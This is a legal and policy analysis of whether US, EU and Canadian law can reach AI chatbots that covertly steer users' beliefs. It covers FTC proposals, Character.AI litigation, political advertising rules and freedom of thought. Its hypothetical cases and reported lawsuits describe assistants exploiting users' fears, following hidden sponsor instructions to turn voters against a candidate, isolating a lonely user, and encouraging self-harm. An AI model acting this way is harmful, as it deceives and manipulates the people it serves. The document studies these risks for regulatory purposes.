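The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) connects the investigation with wider concern about AI safety. Neither the FTC nor the press has said that the investigation covers persuasion.

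### A proposal on undisclosed steering

The FTC has made one proposal that would deal with the content of a chatbot's answers, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published for comment in July. The statement would treat a company as deceptive if it secretly designed its system to pursue an objective other than the user's. The theory is that AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can, so a company that trains its model to distort facts for ideological reasons would be breaking that promise.

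The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy excludes ordinary hallucinations, because nobody designed the system to produce them. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, although a line in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that businesses that adapt somebody else's model could face the same liability risk. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the agency's earlier cases about exaggerated claims of AI capabilities. The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version, and a policy statement would not bind courts.

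This is the closest US regulators have come to protecting what people believe. Of the FTC's statements, it best covers Case C, where a sponsor secretly pays to have an assistant turn a voter against a candidate. A user who relies on that assistant because she thinks it is trying to answer her question has been misled about the product, whatever the answer is about.

Sayyed, a former FTC official, supports the principle that consumers should know when a system has hidden objectives, but doubts the FTC's reasoning. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to be promises, and the FTC has offered little evidence of what users expect about training. Its main statistic is that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This is evidence that people rely on AI, but they might do so while knowing that it balances accuracy against safety or politeness.

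Sayyed's objection about selectivity is more serious. The FTC's examples are mostly about left-wing objectives, while it exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why users would expect them. Sayyed thinks this could lead courts to suspect the agency of policing viewpoints. He would apply the rule to any undisclosed objective if evidence shows that users expected something else and that the difference matters to them. If the FTC followed that advice, the most obvious targets would be commercial, such as a sales commission or a reward for long conversations.

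Sayyed would also limit the theory to facts that the FTC can verify, such as whether a system used data it was supposed to avoid. Applied to personalisation, the theory would be narrow but easy to enforce. If a company promised not to use people's health information to shape its answers and did so anyway, the FTC could prove deception without judging the answers themselves.

### State suits and the Character.AI chats

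State attorneys general have been more willing to sue. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which found that the attorneys general are using general consumer, licensing and privacy laws against AI products. One priority is chatbots that present themselves as substitutes for licensed professionals, and the firm treats Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI as the leading example. A user may falsely believe she is talking to a doctor, but the state can base its case on the missing licence.

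Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, has attracted most of the litigation. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. She relied on product liability, negligence and Florida's consumer law. In 2025 the judge let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families also sued, including Texas parents who alleged that a character had turned their 17-year-old son against them and suggested that killing parents over limits on screen time was understandable.

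Those allegations involve belief change, since the boy allegedly came to see his parents as abusers. But the parents sued over injuries, and cited his new opinion of them as one step in how the injuries happened. The companies agreed to settle these disputes in January 2026. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases. The terms are not public, and no court decided whether the chatbot was defective or the company deceptive.

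Kentucky sued Character.AI in the same month under the state's consumer protection law. In *The Ticker Tape*, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips quotes the Kentucky attorney general's allegation that the company subjected residents to an "uncontrolled experiment" without effective safety measures. She notes that California's attorney general made a similar allegation when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California suit is only weeks old, and neither state appears to have won a judgment.

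Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which made its users' conversations an asset to sell. Markus Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that an early bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and the chat histories, on condition that the records could be transferred without asking users again. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that 42 state attorneys general objected. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The sale, which still needed court approval, would include user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

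Few kinds of data would be more useful to a persuader than years of private conversations with an AI companion, yet US law gives adults little control over the transfer of this data to another company. State privacy laws like Virginia's do not count a transfer in a bankruptcy as a sale of data. The FTC has traditionally objected to transfers that break a company's promise to its customers. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a bankrupt toy retailer that had offered its customer list for sale after saying it would never share it. That argument is much weaker if a company's privacy policy allows a buyer to take over its data.

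### The Texas ban on inciting self-harm or crime

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, deals with influence directly. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. A violation does not require a purchase, a false statement or proof that anyone was hurt. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties for a violation that the company cannot fix range from $80,000 to $200,000.

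The Texas law is narrow because it requires intent. A developer that rewards a chatbot for long conversations may end up with one that encourages a suicidal teenager, without intending that result. The EU AI Act's ban can apply to manipulation that a system learned in training, but the Texas ban probably cannot. An earlier Texas bill, introduced in December 2024, copied much of the EU's wording on manipulative techniques and distorted decisions, but the legislature passed the narrower version.

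The Texas law also concerns what a person may be led to do. A chatbot designed to convince people that violence against officials is justified might break it if a prosecutor could show that the aim was violence, but one designed only to make people despise those officials would not.

### Federal moves against state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the FTC to explain when its own statute overrides them. The FTC responded with its proposal on steering, in which it argues that section 5 displaces a state law to the extent that the two conflict, and gives Colorado's AI Act as its example (FTC, 2026). That act makes companies potentially liable for discriminatory results, which the FTC says could push them to alter accurate answers without telling users.

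An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the FTC's theory is weak for most rules on persuasion. Sayyed points out that a company can obey a state's requirements and tell its users so, which the FTC says would prevent deception. Courts also give little weight to an agency's opinion on such questions without formal rulemaking. The order directed officials drafting a federal AI law not to override state rules on child safety, a category that includes many of the chatbot laws.

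Congress has not blocked state AI laws so far. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in June 2026 Miller and Swift described efforts to block state laws as faltering. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August and warned of a confusing patchwork. The main effect of the efforts to block state laws so far seems to be uncertainty for companies. These efforts do not target general consumer protection laws, on which the Character.AI suits largely depend.

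The FTC's theory could matter more if a state went further and required AI models to give balanced answers about politics, because a company could then claim that the law forced it to distort what its model would otherwise have written.

### The five cases

Case A, the loan, is an ordinary deception case. The deployer presents a paid recommendation as help, and the woman would surely have wanted to know about the commission before borrowing. The FTC would not need to show that using her fear of eviction was wrong in itself. If the loan were expensive enough to cause serious loss, the FTC could also allege unfairness, though the deployer would argue that she could have avoided the loss by comparing lenders.

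Federal financial law has a concept that fits vulnerable consumers better than deception or unfairness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can act against "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of consumers' inability to protect their interests or their reasonable reliance on a company to act for them. This comes close to a ban on exploiting weakness, but it covers only financial products.

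In Case B, the easiest charge would concern any false claim the company made about its companion, such as a promise that it relieves loneliness. The chatbot's own statements might count too. When Andelka Phillips asked several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human, one on a service called Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". But the user in Case B knows she is talking to software, and a remark that her friends do not understand her is hard to prove false. An unfairness charge would require evidence that the companion harmed her health and that she could not reasonably have left. The FTC has accepted psychological harm to children as a ground for unfairness. In 2022, it alleged that the default chat settings in the game Fortnite had exposed children to bullying and traumatic material. It would be harder to persuade the agency in an adult's case.

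The FTC can reach Case C only because the sponsor is hidden. The lies about the candidate are outside its reach because they concern an election, but by hiding the sponsor the deployer has misled the man about what kind of assistant he is using. As under EU consumer law, the deployer could solve its legal problem by prominently disclosing the payment, but this would not end the attack.

Case D involves no sponsor and no lies, and the FTC's proposal requires that a system be designed to steer towards an objective that users would not expect. A regulator might find such an objective if the developer had trained the model to keep people engaged and that training caused the selective answers. Otherwise, the FTC has no case unless the company had advertised the assistant as balanced.

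The help in Case E is lawful because the assistant makes no false claim and the man is better off for taking his blood pressure tablets. If a garlic seller's assistant instead told people that garlic could replace their medication, the seller would need scientific evidence. The FTC has long punished sellers of food and supplements for making health claims without it. In such a case, the agency protects people from a false belief, but only because someone is using that belief to sell a product.

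### What regulators actually punished

Apart from the Fortnite order, which rested partly on harm to children, every surviving FTC order described above punished a false claim. In the Cambridge Analytica, Facebook and OkCupid cases the claim was about data, and in the others it was about what a product could do or what buyers would earn. The families who settled with Character.AI had sued over young people's deaths and injuries, and the pending state suits rely heavily on risks to children. None of the outcomes rested on a change in what users believed. The one order that treated AI-written text as an unfair practice, against Rytr, is no longer in force.

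Enforcement against AI systems that change users' beliefs is difficult partly because unfair influence is hard to prove. Investigators can compare an advertisement with a test result, or a privacy policy with a server log. To show that a chatbot changed a user's mind unfairly, they would need the conversations, some idea of what the user believed before, and a reason for calling the influence unfair that did not depend on whether they liked the user's new opinion.

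The Replika complaint would have made the FTC face these problems, because it challenged users' relationship with the chatbot as well as the advertising. The agency's unpublished study could provide the evidence for such a case. The state suits against Character.AI and OpenAI could also provide it if they reach trial, since the companies would probably have to hand over records of how they trained their chatbots and what they knew about the effects.

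## Political advertising rules applied to chatbots

The laws described so far protect voters mainly as customers, data subjects or users of an interface. Political advertising law covers attempts to influence votes even when nobody is selling anything. The most detailed example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Recital 74 refers to people's rights not to be manipulated and "to form their opinion", and warns that campaigns can use inferred data to exploit voters' vulnerabilities.

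This is close to Case C, where an undisclosed sponsor pays a company to have its assistant use a man's fear of crime to turn him against a candidate. But the regulation applies only to advertising, and it is often unclear whether a chatbot's answer is an advertisement.

### What counts as political advertising

A message must meet two conditions to count as political advertising under Article 3(2). First, it must be of a kind normally provided for payment, be produced through an organisation's "in-house activities", or be part of a political advertising campaign. Second, it must either come from a political actor (such as a party, a candidate or a minister) or someone acting for one, or be "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or the making of a law.

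A message can be political advertising even if no one pays for it and no politician is involved. Payment also has a broad meaning. The European Commission's draft *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), issued for consultation, gives the example of influencers who accept a free trip to Brussels and post about a law under discussion there.

Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026), in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, report that under the Commission's final guidelines a message counts as political advertising only if it is both liable and designed to influence a political outcome such as an election. A message that sways an election by accident is therefore excluded. Under recital 23, the design must be evident from features such as the content, sponsor, timing and audience, and a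 regulator cannot infer it from the message's impact alone.

The regulation does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, or editorial content that no third party has paid for. It also does not regulate the content of advertisements, so a false advertisement can comply.

### Labels, consent and sensitive data

Publishers must prominently label political advertisements. The label must name the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, identify the election concerned, and disclose any targeting. A longer notice states the amount paid and whether the money came from inside the EU. In the three months before an election, companies may not sell advertising about it to most sponsors from outside the EU.

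Article 18's rules on personal data apply to online advertising and are stricter than the GDPR. A company may use personal data to target political advertisements only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly and separately consented to this use. Someone who refuses must still get an equivalent service without the political advertising. Companies may not profile people with the GDPR's special categories of data, even with consent. According to recital 79, this ban covers inferred beliefs, as the GDPR's does.

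A user's general agreement to "personalised answers" would therefore not be enough. The rules may also exclude any use of inferred data, because Article 18 requires companies to have collected the data from the person, and recital 74 describes inferred data as collected indirectly.

### Why the largest platforms stopped selling political advertisements

Meta and Google stopped publishing political advertisements in the EU before the regulation took full effect. According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, Google complained that the definition could cover so many issues that it would be difficult to identify political advertisements reliably at scale. Others have questioned whether this would be too difficult for a company with Google's resources. TikTok also bans political advertisements, and Liberties (2026) monitored how all three companies enforced their bans in Hungary in the months before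 the election campaign. *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* (Calabrese, 2026), a guide for civil society organisations, treats the platforms' own policies as the real barrier to publishing these organisations' messages.

The withdrawal may matter for chatbots, because a campaign that cannot buy advertisements on Facebook has more reason to pay for influence elsewhere. However, no deal to influence a chatbot's answers seems to be public.

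### Is a chatbot's answer an advertisement?

The definition of political advertising does not exclude answers to users' questions. The recitals list sponsored search results as an example, and those also respond to something the user typed. Private conversations are not automatically exempt either, because Recital 48 excludes information that people share by electronic message or telephone only if no political advertising service is involved.

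The deployer could object that recital 41 describes publishers as making advertisements available "to the public", whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person. This objection is fairly weak because Article 3(13) covers anyone who delivers political advertising "through any medium", and a sponsor's instruction affects every user who asks about the election.

The deployer would normally be the publisher, because it delivers the answer. If the deployer uses another company's model, that company might argue that it provides only an "ancillary" service, which the regulation exempts. Under the Commission's draft guidance, whether the exemption applies depends largely on how much the company influences the content and whether it knows it is involved. A developer that does not know about the payment has a good argument for exemption, even though its model writes every word. If an influencer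 takes a sponsor's money and builds a custom chatbot on a general service, the influencer is probably the publisher. The service would be exempt unless somebody had also paid it for that message.

Labels are harder to apply to a chatbot than to a poster because the chatbot's text is different for each user. Publishers will also have to put online political advertisements in a public EU repository, which the Commission must set up. Including every chatbot reply could expose what users had told the assistant, but including only the sponsor's instruction, which would protect users, would not show what they had read.

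It is also unclear whether tailoring an answer counts as targeting. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement "only to a specific person or group of persons". The deployer could argue that the man received the answer because he asked a question, and that his data affected only the wording. But the answer was addressed to him alone, and according to recital 6, targeting usually involves tailored content. Treating tailoring as targeting seems the better reading, since the rules are meant to stop campaigns from exploiting what they know about individual voters. The EDPB is preparing guidelines on targeting, which could settle the point.

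On the broader reading, the rules would apply as follows:

| Who is behind the answer | Political advertising? | Label required? | Article 18 limits on personal data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sponsor pays the deployer (Case C) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A party runs a chatbot on its own website | Yes, as an in-house activity | No | Yes |
| A deployer tilts its own assistant towards a candidate | Probably, as an in-house activity | No | Yes |
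| Nobody intends to influence the vote (Case D) | No | No | No |

The two middle rows follow from recital 24, under which only the targeting rules apply to in-house activities. An owner who instructed an assistant to favour a candidate would therefore not have to tell users. The owner might claim one of the exemptions for opinions, but a company's instruction to its software is hardly an opinion expressed in a personal capacity, and few deployers exercise editorial control over individual replies.

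### Cases C and D side by side

In Case C, a sponsor has paid for the answer, and the instruction to turn voters against a candidate shows that the answer was designed to influence votes. The deployer has broken the labelling rules and used the man's data without separate consent. If predicting how to turn him against a candidate counts as profiling his political opinions, using his data this way would have been unlawful even with consent. Disclosing the sponsor would therefore not make the practice lawful under the regulation, though it might under consumer law. The false claims about the candidate would not themselves break the regulation.

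It is hard to prove that a chatbot's answer has a sponsor, because the user sees only the answer. The regulation gives investigators some help by requiring companies that provide political advertising to keep records of their sponsors and payments for seven years. These companies generally have eight working days to answer an authority's request, or 48 hours in the last month before an election. A deployer that hides a sponsor from its users may well leave it out of its accounts too, so a case might depend on a whistleblower or on finding the instruction itself.

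In Case D, nobody paid for the one-sided answer and no party is involved. It may change his vote, but nobody designed it to. The regulation does not apply, even if a sponsored assistant would have written exactly the same words. (It does not apply to the other three cases either, because none of them concerns an election or a law.)

### Canada's test of placement cost

Canadian law has a similar gap. Hause Lin, who led the voter experiments described earlier, analyses it in *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila. Under the Canada Elections Act, partisan advertising must identify who authorised it. Elections Canada, which administers the act, treats an online message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a "placement cost", such as a fee for advertising space. A party can therefore run a persuasive chatbot on its own website without being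 subject to these rules. The rules also apply only during the official pre-election and election periods.

Lin makes three proposals:

1. Elections Canada should treat paid distribution of a political chatbot as advertising during those periods. This would include paying a website to host the chatbot or paying a distributor for each conversation.
2. Parties and candidates should report chatbot costs in a standard way. The costs of building and running a campaign chatbot already count as election expenses, so they count towards spending limits even when the chatbot is not advertising.
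3. Parliament should pass a narrow law requiring partisan chatbots to tell users all year round that they are AI systems and who sponsors them.

The first two proposals would be fairly easy to adopt because they need only new guidance. Lin also suggests that the computing cost of each conversation resembles the cost of placing an ad. This is less convincing, because a party also pays to run its website, and that does not make the website advertising. Spending limits may not restrain chatbots much, since Lin argues that they persuade voters cheaply.

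Lin recommends that sponsors also keep a written record of what a chatbot may promote or oppose and which claims it must avoid. Such a record would suit the EU as well, since regulators could check the chatbot's instructions without reading users' conversations.

Case C would probably count as advertising in Canada during an election, because the sponsor is paying for access to the deployer's users. Between elections, the sponsor could stay hidden unless Parliament adopted the third proposal. None of the proposals would cover Case D, because they all concern chatbots deployed for or against a party or candidate.

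### US federal and state rules

In the United States, too, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates online political messages mainly when someone pays to place them on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. Political committees, which include candidates' campaigns, must put a disclaimer on all these paid messages and on their own public websites. A US campaign's chatbot would therefore appear on a site that identifies its sponsor, which neither the EU regulation nor the Canadian advertising rules require.

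Other sponsors need a disclaimer only if the message solicits contributions or expressly urges people to elect or defeat a federal candidate. If the sponsor in Case C is not a political committee and the assistant never tells the man how to vote, the sponsor could argue that no disclaimer is necessary. The EU regulation is stricter because its test is whether the message was designed to influence his vote. US federal law also has no equivalent of the EU's consent rule for political targeting. Case D involves no fee, so the FEC's rules on paid messages do not apply.

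Most state laws on AI in elections probably would not cover a chatbot's written answer that imitates no one. Dickinson Wright's *AI in Political Advertising* counts 15 states that regulate AI or other synthetic media in political communications. Some prohibit deceptive media, while others require disclaimers, in some cases only shortly before an election. BBB National Programs' *Before the Ad Runs* describes many of the state laws as responses to deepfakes and notes that federal campaign rules do not require AI labels.

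California's law on bots, in force since 2019, applies more directly. It forbids using a bot to communicate with people in the state while deceiving them about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. It applies even without a payment or a political advertisement. But an operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot, and the man in Cases C and D already knows he is talking to an AI system.

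### The DSA's duty to assess risks to elections

Unlike the advertising rules, the DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks to elections applies even without a sponsor. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT would have to comply as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to do so.

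It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, but they see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess anyway. If Case D happened on ChatGPT, the duty would clearly cover the answer if the assistant had searched the web for news about the candidate, but whether it would cover an answer from the model's training is debatable.

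A useful assessment would test directly for the pattern in Case D. OpenAI could ask its assistant the same question about a candidate using many different user profiles, then compare which policies each answer included. If answers regularly left out other policies because a user's profile recorded a particular fear, the company could stop using such data in answers about elections. The DSA also lets approved researchers request data to study these risks, so they could check the company's conclusions.

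The Commission's 2024 election guidelines for these services, as summarised by EUbusiness, include specific measures on generative AI. The guidelines recommend that services that ban political advertising verify advertisements and enforce the ban. OpenAI recently announced that it would sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI's risk assessment will have to cover these advertisements and that it must publish a repository of them.

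The duty concerns risks to society, so one slanted answer would not give the man in Case D a claim. The company initially chooses its own measures, and assistants below the DSA's size threshold are generally exempt unless they are part of a larger service.

### Should an unpaid answer stay outside?

There is a good argument for leaving Case D out of political advertising law. An unpaid opinion is speech, and the EU regulation excludes personal and editorial opinions for that reason. Advertising rules exist mainly to reveal who is paying, and Case D has no sponsor to disclose. A regulator would instead have to judge whether the answer was balanced, which raises free-speech problems.

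A wider definition of political advertising could lead AI companies to refuse to discuss candidates, much as Meta and Google withdrew political advertisements. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* lists advertiser influence, invented facts and bias among the risks of asking chatbots how to vote, but argues for keeping the advice available.

The argument for treating an assistant differently from a person with an opinion is scale. One provider can hold much the same conversation with millions of people, so a small tilt in its model could affect all of them. Newspapers reach millions too, but their readers see the same article, and rivals can answer it. Each voter sees only their own conversation with an assistant, and nobody outside the company sees them all. The EU regulation also treats reach as relevant. Under recital 30, whether a message goes to an indefinite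 number of people helps determine whether an opinion is personal.

The reply is persuasive, but it supports testing assistants more than treating their answers as advertisements. If a slant matters because it affects millions of conversations, researchers should be able to detect it by comparing thousands of answers, without deciding whether any single answer was fair. The DSA already allows for this at the largest services. Extending a similar duty to smaller assistants that many people consult about elections would deal with Case D better than a label that names no sponsor.

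## Should the law protect belief itself?

Almost none of the laws described so far would give the man in Case D a good complaint. A one-sided answer changed his opinion of a candidate, but nobody sold him anything, paid for the answer or lied to him. This may be a gap in the law or a sensible limit, depending on whether the law should protect belief itself, meaning a person's ability to form opinions without manipulation, whatever she then does with them. The argument for protection has four premises:

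1. Manipulating a person's belief wrongs her even if she never acts on it.
2. Existing law protects people only when a purchase, a breach of data protection law or serious harm is involved.
3. A rule can pick out manipulation without judging which beliefs are true.
4. The rule would do more good than damage to lawful speech.

The argument needs all four, because someone could agree that manipulation is always wrong and still think a law against it would be unworkable or dangerous.

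### Is it wrong to manipulate a belief?

Suppose a colleague falsely tells a woman that her sister has been mocking her. She believes it but says nothing and treats her sister as before. Most people would say that the colleague has wronged her, even if she never acts on the belief.

Philosophers give different explanations of why manipulation is wrong. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, base their explanation on autonomy. An autonomous person can deliberate competently and acts for reasons that she accepts as her own. Hidden influence can stop her from acting for her own reasons even if she does what she would have done anyway. Their account is about decisions, but it extends fairly naturally to beliefs. The user in Case B may never decide anything about her friends, but she now interprets their actions through a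 belief that the companion gave her.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022), he argues that manipulation is wrong because, like lying, it fails to respect people as agents. He adds that it tends to leave them worse off, because it replaces their choices with those of an outsider, who usually knows less about their lives. Only the argument from respect fully supports protecting belief itself, since a change of opinion that affects nothing else in a person's life hardly reduces their welfare.

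One objection is that all persuasion exploits something about the listener. A doctor who knows her patient adores his grandchildren mentions them when advising him to stop smoking. A canvasser talks about burglary on a street that has had several break-ins. Similarly, the assistant in Case E brings up a father's stroke.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) offers one reply, that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator himself thinks they ought to be. The doctor is not manipulating her patient, because she thinks his grandchildren are a good reason to stop smoking. The sponsor in Case C is a manipulator if he knows the stories about the candidate are false.

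Good arguments can also be manipulative. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Moti Gorin imagines a man who wants an acquaintance to kill himself. The man knows the acquaintance would see no point in living if he stopped believing in God, so he gives him rational arguments for atheism. He appeals only to the acquaintance's reason, yet he is plainly manipulating him. Michael Klenk responds to such cases in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) by arguing that manipulators don't care whether their methods help the other person see good reasons.

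Klenk's account suits chatbots better than the other accounts do because it requires neither secrecy nor malice. The assistant in Case D dwells on crime because that fits what it has inferred about the man, and perhaps nobody at the company has checked whether this helps him judge a candidate. But a language model may not care about anything in the relevant sense, so the carelessness would have to be the company's.

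Some writers accept that manipulation interferes with autonomy but think the law should intervene only when it causes damage. Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Manipulation*, notes that many people approve of nudges, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, although some philosophers count them as manipulation. She also cites Klenk's suggestions that a manipulative public health campaign might do enough good to outweigh the wrong, and that people may willingly use a health assistant that manipulates them. She concludes that the test for restricting AI manipulation should be its negative impact, usually harm or loss to an individual or the public.

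The willing user is an exception to the premise, since somebody who chooses a bullying fitness coach has agreed to the bullying. The health campaign is not an exception if its benefits have to outweigh a wrong, because it still commits that wrong.

The premise therefore holds when someone knowingly manipulates a person without their consent, as in Cases A and C. It is less certain in Cases B and D, where nobody planned the influence. The premise also doesn't establish that the law should intervene. Sunstein notes that lies and cruelty are not illegal in themselves, and warns that a general legal right not to be manipulated could be vague and too broad. He would start by prohibiting particular practices, mainly those in which manipulation amounts to theft.

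### How large is the gap in existing law?

Taken literally, the second premise is false. The best counter-example is the EU regulation on political advertising, which a deployer breaks by hiding a sponsor's payment for an attack on a candidate, even if every user ignores the AI's answer. The GDPR's fairness principle does not require a minimum level of harm either. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive bans subliminal techniques in television commercials whether or not they work.

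These examples weaken the premise less than they seem to, because each law replaces the purchase or injury with another condition. The political advertising rules apply only to messages designed to influence an election or a proposed law. The GDPR applies only where personal data is involved, and the television rule applies only to commercials. A regulator can apply any of these laws without finding that someone interfered with a person's beliefs.

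France has come closer than most countries to a law on manipulating minds outside commerce. Its 2001 statute on abusive sects punishes people who exploit someone in a state of psychological subjection, including subjection produced by techniques that impair judgement. But the exploitation must lead the victim to do, or fail to do, something that seriously harms her. A group that uses the same techniques only to convince her of strange doctrines does not commit this offence.

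American lawsuits about chatbots also depend on harm. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a California court has coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs. Although these allegations concern belief, the plaintiffs are suing over an allegedly dangerous product and the psychological harm they say it caused.

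Boine (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, argues that the EU's ban on manipulative AI misses many manipulative practices because it rests on mistaken ideas about human rationality and free will. The criticism has some merit, since both consumer law and the AI Act compare a distorted decision with one that an informed person would make. But it also creates a problem for anyone who wants a wider ban. If people rarely reason the way the law assumes, it is harder to say which influences impaired their reasoning and which were ordinary.

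No general rule in the EU or the United States protects an adult's beliefs from manipulation unless the case also involves something else, such as a sale, a sponsor, a misuse of data or a serious injury.

### Can a rule avoid judging which beliefs are true?

Cases E and D are a good test of the third premise. In both, the assistant knows what a man fears, chooses material to suit him and says nothing false. Most people would welcome the conversation about blood pressure tablets and feel uneasy about the one on the candidate.

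Part of the difference is that the man in Case E ended up with a true belief, but a rule that relied on this would require regulators to decide what is true. That might be tolerable for beliefs about garlic and blood pressure, because there is good medical evidence, but it would not be for beliefs about a candidate.

The other difference is that the assistant in Case E describes the evidence fairly, while the one in Case D leaves out most of the candidate's policies. A rule based on this difference looks more neutral because it concerns method. But to call the answer in Case D incomplete, a regulator would need a view on which policies matter to a voter. A voter who cares only about crime might think he got exactly what he wanted.

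A useful way to test a rule is to keep the method of influence the same and reverse the belief it promotes. If a sponsor secretly pays for an answer, the concealment is equally objectionable whether the answer attacks a candidate or praises her, so a rule against hidden payments or hidden instructions passes. A rule against false statements of fact requires judging truth, but only for particular claims, as courts already do in defamation and advertising cases. A rule against one-sided answers fails, because somebody must first decide what the balanced answer would be.

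A Greek statute from the 1930s protected belief in much the way that reformers want. It criminalized attempts to undermine someone's religious beliefs by inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety. The European Court of Human Rights considered the statute in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, had visited the wife of an Orthodox cantor to discuss religion, and the Greek courts convicted him.

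The Court distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from improper proselytism, which could include offering material advantages to gain converts or putting improper pressure on people in distress or need. It held that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion because the Greek courts had not shown that he had used improper means. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it accepted air force officers' convictions for trying to convert airmen under their command, who might find it hard to refuse, but not their convictions for preaching to civilians.

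Neither judgment depended on whose religion was true, so a court can sometimes separate unfair influence from fair persuasion by looking at pressure and power. But although the statute was neutral on its face, the authorities used it mainly against religious minorities, and they arrested Kokkinakis more than 60 times for proselytism. A government could use a law against manipulative chatbots in the same way, by finding manipulation mostly in opinions it disliked.

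Violations of a rule that protected belief would also be hard to prove. To show that an assistant distorted someone's belief, a regulator would have to know what that person would have believed otherwise. A purchase at least has a date, a price and a product to compare with others, but few people keep a record of their opinions. A chatbot with memory may have one, as when ChatGPT saved a paragraph on a user's views about abortion, but an investigator would have to read private conversations to get it.

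There is also no neutral baseline for measuring the assistant's influence. Without it, the man in Case D might have read a partisan newspaper or asked a friend who shared his fears. His own account is unreliable too. If he still holds the new belief, he will probably say the arguments convinced him, and if he regrets it, he has a reason to blame the assistant.

American courts faced a similar difficulty in cases about doctors who failed to warn patients of risks. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington distrusted injured patients' hindsight about what they would have chosen, so it asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if properly informed. This test works tolerably well for surgery but not for elections, since no court could say what a prudent voter would think of a candidate.

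Experiments avoid this difficulty by comparing groups, but an average does not show whether manipulation changed a particular man's mind. The third premise therefore holds for rules about a company's conduct, such as hiding a sponsor or lying, but fails for a rule that requires proof of a distorted belief.

### Freedom of thought

The fourth premise is about whether a rule's benefit outweighs its burden on speech, and supporters of protection often argue that it does because of freedom of thought. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect this freedom in similar words.

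Both articles distinguish between showing a belief and having one. A state may limit worship, teaching and other ways of showing a belief, for example to protect public safety or other people's rights. It may not limit the freedom to have or change a belief, which lawyers call the *forum internum*. The UN Human Rights Committee confirmed in 1993 that the Covenant permits no limits on this inner freedom. Article 19 of the Covenant similarly protects the right to hold opinions without interference.

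The inner side is absolute because the usual reasons for limiting a right do not apply to it. States limit rights mainly to protect other people, and a thought that someone neither expresses nor acts on cannot hurt them. A government with the power to control thoughts could also remove the opposition that restrains its other powers. (The protection is slightly weaker in Europe, since the Convention does not list Article 9 among the rights that states may never suspend in an emergency.)

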